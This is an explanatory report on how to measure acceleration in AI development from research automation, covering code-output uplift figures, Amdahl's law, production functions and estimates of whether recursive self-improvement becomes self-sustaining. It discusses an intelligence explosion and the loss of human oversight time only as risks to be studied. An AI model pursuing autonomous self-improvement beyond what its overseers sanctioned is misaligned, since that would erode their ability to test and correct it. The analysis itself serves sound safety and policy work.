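# Measuring cumulative acceleration in AI development: why there is no agreed metric and what consistent published metrics would require

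## What it means for AI development to accelerate

Acceleration in AI development is an increase in the speed at which AI systems become more capable. It has become a practical question because AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones, by having them write code, run experiments and prepare training data. This is called research automation, and the companies report that it saves them a great deal of time. Whether it also makes the models improve faster, by how much, and whether those gains lead to further gains are separate questions. Published figures range from under 2x to over 50x, and much of that spread arises because people use the same name for different measurements.

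### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It is usually a large language model, which is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Companies train frontier models in two main stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text and other data, and each error shifts the numbers slightly. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, and an automatic check or a second model scores the attempts. Training then makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

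Much other work surrounds these two stages. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, divides this work by job. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write the code for those experiments, monitor them to prevent crashes, look for bugs and efficiency gains, and build the simulated environments in which models are trained. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, makes nearly the same distinction in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. It says Claude already matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but lags well behind them in choosing goals.

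Experiments take up so much of this effort because full training runs are too expensive for trial and error. Researchers test ideas on small models, then combine the few that work in the next large run. This produces better methods, and one can measure the improvement by how much less computing a company needs to reach a fixed level of performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing needed to match the pretraining performance of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

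The same economists separate the inputs into human researchers, experiment compute (chip time for trial runs), training compute (chip time for the model itself), data and AI labour. AI labour, the newest input, is existing models working on the research, which uses chip time of its own (inference compute). An employee of one frontier company told the 2025 workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have made himself.

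AI development can accelerate for reasons other than the use of AI. If a company doubles its experiment compute, for example, its models may start improving faster without any contribution from AI labour. Attribution means estimating how much of an acceleration comes from the use of AI and how much from chips, staff, data or luck.

### Level, rate and acceleration

On any scale of capability, the level is how good the best model is now, the rate is how much the level rises in a given time, and acceleration is a rise in the rate. Suppose a company tests its best model at the end of each year and gets these invented scores:

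| End of year | Score (level) | Gain during the year (rate) | Change in the gain (acceleration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 110 | 10 | |
| 2 | 120 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 130 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 150 | 20 | +10 |
| 5 | 170 | 20 | 0 |

For the first three years, the company gains ten points a year, so its progress does not accelerate, even though every model beats all its predecessors. If ten points were an enormous step, the models would be very capable and improving very fast, but there would still be no acceleration.

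Progress accelerates only in year 4. The size of the acceleration can be expressed as a rate ratio, which is the current rate divided by the rate in a stated earlier period, called the baseline period. With years 1 to 3 as the baseline, year 4 has a ratio of 20/10, or 2x, so the company makes as much progress in that year as it did in two baseline years. Year 5 also has a ratio of 2x, although the rate has stopped rising by then. A ratio means little without its baseline period, because changing the baseline changes the ratio even when the scores stay the same. With years 2 to 4 as the baseline, when the average gain was 13.3 points a year, the ratio for year 5 drops to 1.5x.

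Cumulative acceleration would look different. After year 4 the yearly gains would keep growing, to 40 points and then 80, say, because each better model made the next improvement easier to find. Even then the scores could not establish the cause, since a company that kept buying more chips might post the same gains. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes this point with a mathematical model. In it, extra compute or staff can produce rapid progress with no self-amplification at all, while a loop that has only just become self-amplifying may build too slowly for anyone to tell it from an ordinary speed-up. (The table also takes for granted that a point at 160 is worth as much as a point at 110, which nobody can assume of a real scale.)

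### Four quantities under one word

When people say that AI is accelerating AI development, they may mean any of four things.

Uplift on a task is how many times more of that work a person gets done with AI than without it. A machine learning researcher at the 2025 workshop said that, on well-chosen tasks, models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. The qualification matters because few people spend the whole week on such tasks.

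The output of a research organisation is how much research the whole company completes in a month, compared with what it would complete without AI. This reflects time spent waiting for chips, in meetings and on work the models cannot do, so it is likely to be lower than the uplift on the tasks where AI helps most. Research also has no natural unit, so people count things such as lines of code instead, or ask staff for an estimate.

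The rate of capability progress is how fast AI models improve on a stated scale, and the rate ratio compares that rate with the rate in a baseline period. A company can double its research output without doubling the rate of capability progress if the extra research is less valuable or good ideas have become harder to find. The rate can also double for reasons unrelated to AI labour.

Lastly, AI development can become a feedback loop that speeds itself up. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI systems are enough to accelerate progress even when human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stop growing. This condition either holds or fails at a given time, and a large multiple for one of the other quantities does not show that it holds.

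Anthropic's essay makes claims of all four kinds. The largest number, about 52x, comes from a test Anthropic gives each model it releases, in which the model tries to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a 3x improvement in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. The figure measures how much faster the code runs after Claude edits it. It doesn't measure time saved, so it isn't an uplift in the strict sense, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. Reading it as "research goes 52 times as fast" confuses the speed of a program with the speed of a worker, and one task with the whole job.

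Anthropic gives two figures for its own organisation. Its typical engineer merged 8x as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the median of 130 research staff polled in March 2026 estimated that they produced around 4x as much with Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. The first figure measures change over time, whereas the second estimates the effect of having AI tools at a single point in time. Anthropic says the 8x almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, and it expects the true value of the 4x to be somewhat lower. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, starts from the same code count but estimates a different quantity, the uplift for Anthropic's researchers, whose job is only partly coding. He calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone imply an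 uplift of more than 2x. He presents this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

Anthropic writes that the length of task AI models can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months previously. The doubling rate has therefore risen by a factor of 7/4, or 1.75. This figure is based on models' performance on METR's public test, so it would be the same if the whole change came from bigger computers. The three Claude models that Anthropic lists as illustrations are a poor guide to the trend, because progress slowed across them. The length of task they could complete rose from about four minutes to an hour and a half in one year (four and a half doublings) and then to 12 hours in the next (three doublings).

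The essay's boldest claim is that even a conservative reading of the evidence "still implies compounding acceleration". It argues that people now spend most of their time setting direction while Claude does the rest, so each person steers far more work and the company moves much faster than before. These points concern output, and they would also hold if AI tools had made Anthropic several times faster in a single lasting step, like the company in year 5 of the table. Showing that acceleration compounds would require evidence that each better model speeds up development of the next by enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of the research, and the essay has no measurement of that.

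### The intelligence explosion and recursive self-improvement

The statistician I. J. Good described a runaway loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He argued that a machine that far surpassed people in every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues dispute that this is certain, because diminishing returns or a shortage of some input could hold back even fully automated research.

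The loop is now often called recursive self-improvement (RSI), a term with two meanings. An Associated Press report published in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, found that some AI companies apply the term to any use of AI to help improve models, while others apply it only to AI that improves models entirely on its own. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the reporters that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next, which counts as RSI in the broad sense. Anthropic uses the narrow sense, an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says it has not reached that point. Experts who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether RSI has begun because they define it differently.

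Neither meaning settles how fast AI will progress. The broad one includes feedback too weak to notice, and Cunningham and colleagues say it could fit almost any technology in history. They analyze self-sustaining acceleration instead because people use the term so inconsistently. The narrow meaning focuses on the day when the last human leaves the loop, but much could happen before then. METR (2026), reviewing a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026, objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Burtsev also looks at what can happen before full automation. In his account, people may stay in the loop, and what matters is how much of each improvement survives testing and review and reaches the next model.

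### Why the rate matters in practice

Testing a model takes calendar time. Suppose the company in the table starts a successor each time its score rises by ten points. For the first three years, its safety staff have twelve months with each model to look for dangerous abilities, let outsiders check the results and fix any problems before the next one arrives. From year 4 they have six months. If the company instead keeps to one new model a year, each successor from year 4 is twice as far ahead of the last model anyone examined. Toner and colleagues count faster progress as one of the two main risks of research automation, along with people understanding and controlling less of the work. It leaves researchers, executives, policymakers and the public less time to notice a new capability and respond to it, and it may widen the gap between a company's internal models and those outsiders can see.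 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the pace "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase".

OpenAI has replied that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. That would help where safety work consists of coding and running experiments, but less where the slow part is people reading results, arguing over them and making a decision.

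Some companies have also written the rate into their safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early-warning threshold. Such a rule works only if everyone knows which quantity it limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's rate of capability progress had roughly doubled, while staff with the best internal model put their own productivity at about twelve times what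 it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic would be well within an arbitrary limit of 3x on the first measure but far over it on the second.

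## From time saved on a task to faster AI progress

A tool that makes coding ten times faster does not make AI models improve ten times as fast, because the speedup shrinks at each stage between the two. Coding and the other tasks that AI speeds up are only part of a researcher's job, researchers are only one of the inputs to research, and research is only one source of better models.

### Amdahl's law

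Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week coding, and an AI tool makes coding ten times faster. The 20 hours of coding shrink to two, but the other 20 hours, spent on meetings, reading, planning experiments and interpreting results, stay the same. The same work now takes 22 hours, so the researcher is 40/22, or about 1.82, times as productive.

Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If p is the share of time that a task took before the speed-up, and s is the speed-up on that task, then:

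overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The result cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), however large s becomes. If p is one half, the limit is 2x, so a tool that wrote code instantly would only double the researcher's output. Anthropic says it has already had this problem, because human review of code became a bottleneck once its engineers were producing far more of it.

It matters that p is measured before the tool arrives. If the researcher later spends 20 hours of a week coding with AI and 20 hours on everything else, doing all of that by hand would take 200 hours plus 20, or 5.5 times as long. Both calculations assume that coding takes half the researcher's time and that AI makes it ten times faster, but the one using p gives only 1.82x. The larger figure counts the hours every piece of code would have taken by hand, including code the researcher would never have bothered to write that way.

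*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, calls figures like the 5.5x "current work acceleration". Its preferred measure is "serial labour acceleration", which is how much faster everyone would have to work without AI for the company to be just as well off. Having four times the staff helps a company less than having its existing staff work four times as fast, so if AI helps as much as quadrupling the staff would, the serial labour acceleration is less than 4x.

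### An illustrative chain

The numbers in this example are chosen for easy arithmetic and do not describe any real company.

1. Coding is half of the job and becomes 10x faster. By Amdahl's law, the researcher is 1.82x as productive.
2. The company has no more chips for experiments than before, and research output grows with the square root of labour. Output therefore rises by √1.82, or 1.35x.
3. Research supplies half of capability growth. The other half comes from larger training runs, which the tool does not affect. The rate ratio is 0.5 × 1.35 + 0.5 × 1, or 1.17x.

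A tenfold speed-up in coding has made the models improve 17% faster. This is the immediate change, and how long it lasts depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find (the returns parameter, r).

Two of these assumptions can be compared with data. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, the exponent on each input equals that input's share of the budget. A square root (an exponent of 0.5) therefore suits a company that spends half its research budget on people. The economists cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. An exponent of one third would lower the final ratio to 1.11x.

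They also collect estimates of how much progress each year has come from research and how much from larger training runs. Better methods have cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 10 a year, while the computing used in training has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. If the two multiply, research has supplied roughly 40% to 60% of their combined growth, measured in doublings. In practice the two are harder to separate, because some better methods help only in very large training runs.

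The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the other three as they were. The last column takes each to its extreme.

| Assumption | Lower value | In the chain | Higher value | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the job that AI speeds up | 25%: 1.07x | 50%: 1.17x | 80%: 1.44x | 100%: 2.08x |
| Speed-up on that share | 3x: 1.11x | 10x: 1.17x | 100x: 1.20x | unlimited: 1.21x |
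| Exponent on labour | 0.3: 1.10x | 0.5: 1.17x | 0.7: 1.26x | 1: 1.41x |
| Research's share of capability growth | one third: 1.12x | one half: 1.17x | two thirds: 1.23x | all: 1.35x |

The share of the job matters most and is the only assumption that can push the ratio past 2x by itself. The speed-up on the task, which is the number companies like to publish, hardly matters beyond 10x. At 10x, coding takes only two of the 22 hours, so little time is left to save. A model that begins to help with choosing experiments would therefore do more for progress than one that writes code ten times faster than its predecessor. The ratio ranges from 1.02x with all four assumptions at their lower values to 2.3x with all four at their higher values.

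### Whether compute holds research back

The square root in the chain is a guess about how labour and experiment compute combine. Economists model this with a production function, a formula that calculates output from inputs. Here L is labour, E is experiment compute and Y is research output, with all three set to 1 before AI arrives.

With perfect complements, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes:

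Y = min(E, L)

If every idea needs one large experiment to test it, faster researchers just wait longer for chips. Compute is then an absolute bottleneck.

The Cobb-Douglas function is less strict:

Y = E^γ × L^(1 − γ)

γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of compute. Extra labour always raises output, but each doubling of labour multiplies output by the same factor, which is less than two. When γ is one half, output rises with the square root of labour, as in the chain.

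Both are special cases of the function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

Y = [γE^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. At σ = 0 they are perfect complements, and as σ approaches 1 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. If σ is below 1, the amount of compute limits output however much labour is added, but if σ is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough to avoid that limit.

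This is what happens to research output when labour grows, compute stays fixed and the two have equal weight:

| Labour | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.82x | 1x | 1.29x | 1.35x | 1.38x |
| 10x | 1x | 1.82x | 3.16x | 4.33x |
| 100x | 1x | 1.98x | 10x | 30x |

For the modest gain in the example, the choice of formula makes little difference unless compute and labour are very strong complements. When AI multiplies research labour by 10 or 100, the choice largely determines the result. People who agree about the effect of AI tools today can therefore disagree widely about the effect of full automation.

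Better researchers could plausibly get more from the same chips by dropping weak ideas early, catching bugs before a run starts and designing smaller experiments. But results from small models do not always hold for large ones, so researchers eventually have to run large tests too.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can substitute computing for employees, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If the companies could easily substitute one for the other, they should have bought much more computing per employee, and they did. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which makes the two inputs good substitutes.

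The economists then repeated the estimate for the same companies and years, but instead of raw computing they counted how many experiments near the size of the frontier model a company could afford. They did this because useful experiments have to grow as frontier models grow. Measured this way, experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, and σ came out at −0.10, which points to the opposite conclusion from the first estimate. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

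Neither estimate is strong evidence. Both rely on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts included staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute over time, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The first estimate treats raw compute as the right measure, but if it were, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the answer.

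AI labour also needs chips, which makes the chip shortage harder to assess. OpenAI reported in its July 2026 announcement of GPT-5.6 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite this figure, found no published data on the fraction of research spending that goes to such agents at any company. Chips running coding agents cannot run experiments at the same time, so holding experiment compute fixed, as the chain does, may overstate how much the tools speed up progress.

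Without better estimates, forecasters choose an exponent by judgement. Redwood Research uses a Cobb-Douglas function with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, and attributes two thirds of AI progress to research. On those numbers, staff who work 4x as fast produce 2.15x as much research, and models improve 1.75x as fast. Doubling the pace of progress would require staff to work about 5.3x as fast.

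The post also treats labour exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 as somewhat plausible, which would change the uplift needed for a doubling to 3.7x and 21x respectively. Anthropic has said that a doubling would need uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", when its staff were reporting about 4x. That implies about 40x, which corresponds to a labour exponent of only 0.25 in Redwood's formula. Redwood thinks 40x is far too high if Anthropic means a true speed-up of its staff, and suggests that the survey may have measured something vaguer.

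### Eight times more code

Anthropic's figure of 8x as much merged code per engineer bears on the first step in the chain, from faster coding to a more productive researcher. The introduction to Anthropic's essay gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, but the body gives it as 2024 and adds that daily output per engineer stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 before climbing in 2025. The 2024 baseline is the one to use, since an average that included 2025 would already contain some of the increase.

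The essay describes the result as the output of "the typical engineer", although Kwa notes that it is total code divided by the number of contributors. A few very prolific people could raise that average a lot. Anthropic itself calls the 8x figure "almost certainly an overstatement" because counting lines measures quantity rather than quality.

The amount of code someone writes depends on both their speed and the hours they spend coding, so producing eight times as much code doesn't necessarily mean coding eight times faster. If the researcher in the chain coded 8x faster and kept producing code and other work in the same proportion, they would produce 1.78x as much of both, by Amdahl's law. Someone who coded only 4.8x faster, but went from spending half the week on code to spending 83% of it, would produce 8x as much code.

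Kwa's argument that the uplift for Anthropic's researchers exceeds 2x starts from this difference. He treats code and all other work as two inputs to a researcher's output, and assumes that AI gives no help with the other work. In the Cobb-Douglas version, if β is the share of time spent coding before AI and M is the increase in code, the uplift U is:

U = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

The CES version adds the hourly speed-up in coding, g, and lets researchers shift their time to wherever it is most useful:

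U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

In this formula, σ measures how well code can substitute for other work. When σ = 0, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with β as p and g as s. Amdahl's law therefore assumes that a researcher needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Code output could then at most double, however fast coding became. If the new lines are comparable with the old, an eightfold rise therefore implies that researchers can replace some of their other work with code. For instance, they might try five versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to try.

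Nobody outside Anthropic knows g or σ, but the eightfold rise restricts how they can combine. Kwa calculates these cases:

| σ | Hourly speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift barely changes as σ varies. If code is a poor substitute for other work, coding must have become far faster to explain the 8x, and researchers gain by spending the freed hours elsewhere. If code is a good substitute, a modest speed-up is enough, because researchers shift much of their time to coding. Kwa points out that this stability is partly a numerical coincidence, since the effect of σ nearly vanishes when M is close to e², or 7.4.

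His result is more sensitive to the share of time spent coding. Kwa uses one half, roughly the median of the values people tell him are reasonable, and says that a fuller analysis should vary it. In the Cobb-Douglas version, a share of one third gives exactly 2x, and a smaller share gives less. The estimate could also be too low, since it rises from 2.83x to 3.22x if AI makes the rest of the work even 1.3x faster.

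Kwa also tries a version in which AI helps much more with low-stakes code than with high-stakes code. Much of the extra output is then worth less, and the uplift falls to between 2.33x and 2.66x.

### How much the extra code is worth

When half the job is spent coding, the Cobb-Douglas estimate stays above 2x only if the output of comparable code rose more than fourfold. For that, the new lines must be worth, on average, more than half as much as the old ones.

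Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, agrees that a 2x uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa has changed his mind too much because of a single metric. If AI code is 1.5x as long for the same function, and about half of what remains after correcting for length has very little value, Rush estimates that the real increase is closer to 2.5x. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, that would be an uplift of about 1.6x.

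There is little data on verbosity. In METR's early 2025 trial with open-source developers, the developers who could be compared wrote 1.22x to 2.57x as many lines of code when allowed to use AI. Kwa takes 1.83x as a rough middle value, which reduces the 8x figure to 4.4x. In his version with two kinds of code, the uplift is then 1.84x to 2.08x.

Kwa argues that verbosity probably cannot explain most of the rise. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5x the baseline in late 2025, 5.8x in early 2026 and 8x in the next quarter. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, and the newer models do not seem much wordier, so the later increases must have come mainly from something else. But he acknowledges that researchers who no longer have time to read their code may let it grow bloated.

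That answer is weaker against the concern about low-value code. Better agents reduce the effort that marginal projects take, so the share of low-value code could grow along with the total. Kwa has seen this at METR, where people have built a web interface for watching agents at work, or redone a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. The CES formula accounts for some of this, because extra code is worth less and less when σ is low. In another post, Redwood Research guessed that engineers would become less than 2x as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce.

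Another question is whose code is counted, which Rush thinks matters more than Kwa does. Anthropic sells software as well as training models, and a new product feature may earn money without helping anyone build the next model. Kwa concedes that research would accelerate less if the uplift were concentrated in jobs outside research.

The deepest disagreement is about how researchers spend their time. Kwa assumes that they divide it in the way that most advances their research, and infers from the large amount of new code that code must be valuable. Someone convinced that research needs code and judgement in nearly fixed proportions could instead infer that people are writing more code than the research needs. Kwa grants that writing code with AI can be fun, and that convenience and company policy also affect how people use their time. Anthropic could narrow the dispute by publishing how many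 hours its researchers spend coding and how much shorter its new code is without redundant lines.

Kwa considers about 2.5x a reasonable central estimate. With Redwood's exponent and its two-thirds share for research, that becomes 1.66x as much research and a rate ratio of about 1.4x. The same calculation gives a rate ratio of about 1.2x for the 1.6x derived from Rush's figures. Both ratios are consistent with Anthropic's April 2026 statement that AI had brought it "well short of" a doubling in its overall pace of progress.

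All of these figures hold compute fixed to isolate AI's contribution, but no frontier company keeps its compute fixed. Kwa estimates that compute grows 3x a year. With an exponent of 0.45, that growth alone multiplies research effort by about 1.6 every year, nearly as much as his central estimate implies coding agents have in total so far.

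## When acceleration is cumulative

A rate ratio of 2x is not enough to tell whether acceleration is cumulative. If it is, the ratio keeps rising, for example to 3x and then 5x. Otherwise, the ratio may stay at 2x or fall back towards 1x as easy improvements run out.

### Better researchers against harder problems

Better AI does more research, which speeds progress up, but researchers find the easiest improvements first, which slows it down. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to halve the computing power needed to run it, so after two months the same chips can run two such researchers. Suppose the second halving takes six papers and the third takes 18. The two researchers need three months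 for the second, and the resulting four need four and a half months for the third, so progress is slowing down. If the second halving instead takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. Progress speeds up when each halving takes less than twice as much work as the one before, and slows down when it takes more.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes the same contest with a standard equation from the economist Charles Jones:

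g = c × E^a × A^(−b)

Here A is the quality of AI software, and g is its growth rate. Software covers everything except the chips: architectures, training methods, data and the tools around a model. E now stands for all research effort, not just experiment compute as in the last section, and c is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps at a given moment, and b measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better.

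If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as good does twice as much research. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(a − b), so as A increases, the growth rate rises if r = a/b is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. When effort grows steadily, r is also the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort, which is how researchers try to measure it.

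Take b = 0.5. With a = 0.6, r is 1.2 and each doubling of A takes about 7% less time than the last. With a = 0.4, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7% more. The table starts both cases at six months, Forethought's rough estimate of the pace in 2025:

| Doubling of A | r = 1.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 2nd | 5.6 months | 6.4 months |
| 3rd | 5.2 months | 6.9 months |
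| 4th | 4.9 months | 7.4 months |
| 11th | 3.0 months | 12.0 months |

After ten doublings, the doubling time has halved in the first case and doubled in the second. But the first three doublings take about 17 months in the first case and 19 in the second, and nobody measures software progress precisely enough to detect that difference. Epoch AI estimated that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Every figure in the first four rows except 4.9 lies inside that interval.

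The value of r gives the direction of the change, and the gap between a and b determines its speed. If a were 1.2 and b were 1, r would still be 1.2, but each doubling would take 13% less time than the last. Progress can also be fast when r is below 1. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but the software still becomes about 30 times better in just under a year.

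Taken literally, the case with r = 1.2 reaches infinite software quality after about seven and a half years, because the doubling times shrink towards zero. The philosopher Toby Ord objects to this part of the mathematics in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He shows that growth can reach a vertical asymptote only if the generation time, the time one trip around the feedback loop takes, rapidly approaches zero. With a fixed generation time, growth can be faster than exponential but can't become infinite in a finite time.

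Training a frontier model takes months, so Ord's condition is demanding. Forethought suggests that companies could use better algorithms to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold efficiency gain could cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for training a larger model. To meet Ord's condition, companies would have to keep shortening every step in the cycle, including experiments and testing.

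### What partial automation changes

While people still do part of the research, software that is twice as good does not double the research effort. Let φ be the percentage by which effort rises when A rises by 1%. φ is 1 under full automation and lower before that. The loop speeds itself up only if its strength, r × φ, exceeds 1. If r is 1.2, φ has to exceed 0.83, and if φ is 0.5, r has to exceed 2.

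A feedback loop with a strength, r × φ, below 1 still speeds up progress. If the supply of staff and chips grows steadily, the growth rate eventually settles at 1/(1 − r × φ) times what it would be without the loop. A strength of 0.5 therefore doubles the long-run growth rate and a strength of 0.8 multiplies it by five, with no further acceleration once it settles.

Here are three companies that all have a rate ratio of 2x today. Each started from a doubling time of six months, with b = 0.5:

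| Company | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump in research effort | 2x | 1.3x | 1.1x |
| Loop with a constant strength of 0.5 | 2x | 2x | 2x |
| Full automation, fixed chips, r = 1.2 | 2x | 2.8x | 4.5x |

The company with the one-off jump adopts a better tool and never improves it. The company uses up the easy ideas sooner, and its growth falls back to the rate its staff and chips can support. The speed-up would last for years only if b were close to zero.

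Companies are also automating more of the work over time, so φ is rising. Each rise lifts the rate of progress towards a higher plateau. A company's progress could therefore accelerate for several years in a row, and look cumulative, even if its loop never reached a strength of 1.

### Published estimates of r

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Volunteers propose changes, and the project measures how much each accepted change improves the program's play. Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have produced the same improvement, and measured effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The estimate is just below the threshold of 1, but the threshold is within the range of uncertainty.

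Other fields have no such record. For four of them, Epoch AI had only an average rate of software progress over several years, and it measured effort by counting the authors who published relevant work. It combined each average with loose prior assumptions to get a distribution for r. Forethought lists the central estimates:

| Field | Progress data | Estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | frequent measurements | 0.8 |
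| Linear programming (optimization under constraints) | one average | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | one average | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | one average | 1.6 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | one average | 3.5 |

For image recognition, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is 0.8 to 2.4, and none of the four estimates is significantly above 1. With a single observation per field, Epoch AI could not test whether the equation fits. Some of the data also measure the wrong thing. The theory depends on how much compute a given AI needs to run, because that determines how many copies do research, but the image recognition data measure training compute and the reinforcement learning data measure how much experience a system needs.

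All five are well above the figure for the US economy as a whole, which Epoch AI puts at about 0.25 and an earlier study at 0.32. But *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), the paper behind Epoch AI's summary, reports remarkably weak statistical evidence that the usual measure of US research effort affects productivity.

Forethought starts from these estimates and adjusts them by judgement. It raises r by up to a factor of two because improvements in fine-tuning, tools and running speed multiply the gains from better training. It allows another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency measures miss. This gives a range of 1 to 4. Forethought then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers made this progress while their computing power was growing, and a software-only loop would lack that growth.

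Under Redwood Research's assumptions, the last adjustment is about the right size. If labour has an exponent of 0.55 and compute stays fixed, r falls to 0.55 times its measured value, so the range of 1 to 4 becomes 0.55 to 2.2. With an exponent of one third, the range would be 0.33 to 1.3. The upward adjustments have less support. Forethought concludes that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely" if hardware stays constant after full automation. Without Forethought's two doublings, and with a labour exponent of 0.55, the image recognition estimate would be 0.77 and only the SAT solver estimate would exceed 1.

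### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop as it works today, with people still in it. They treat acceleration as self-sustaining if r × φ exceeds 1, where φ is the response of research effort to more capable AI multiplied by the response of capability to better algorithms.

They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI's data imply that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort, which means each point must raise effort by roughly 15%.

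Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. If staff became 4x as productive over those 16 points, as Anthropic's survey suggests, the gain was about 9% per point and the strength of the loop is 0.56. They conclude that AI progress is probably not self-sustaining at present, though the loop appears to be getting stronger. A constant strength of 0.56 would still eventually make progress 2.3 times as fast as with no loop.

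The result depends heavily on the premises. Each row below changes the published calculation in the way described:

| Premise | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| As published | 0.56 |
| r is 0.83, as in chess | 0.47 |
| A 4x uplift raises research effort only 2.1x (Redwood's exponent) | 0.31 |
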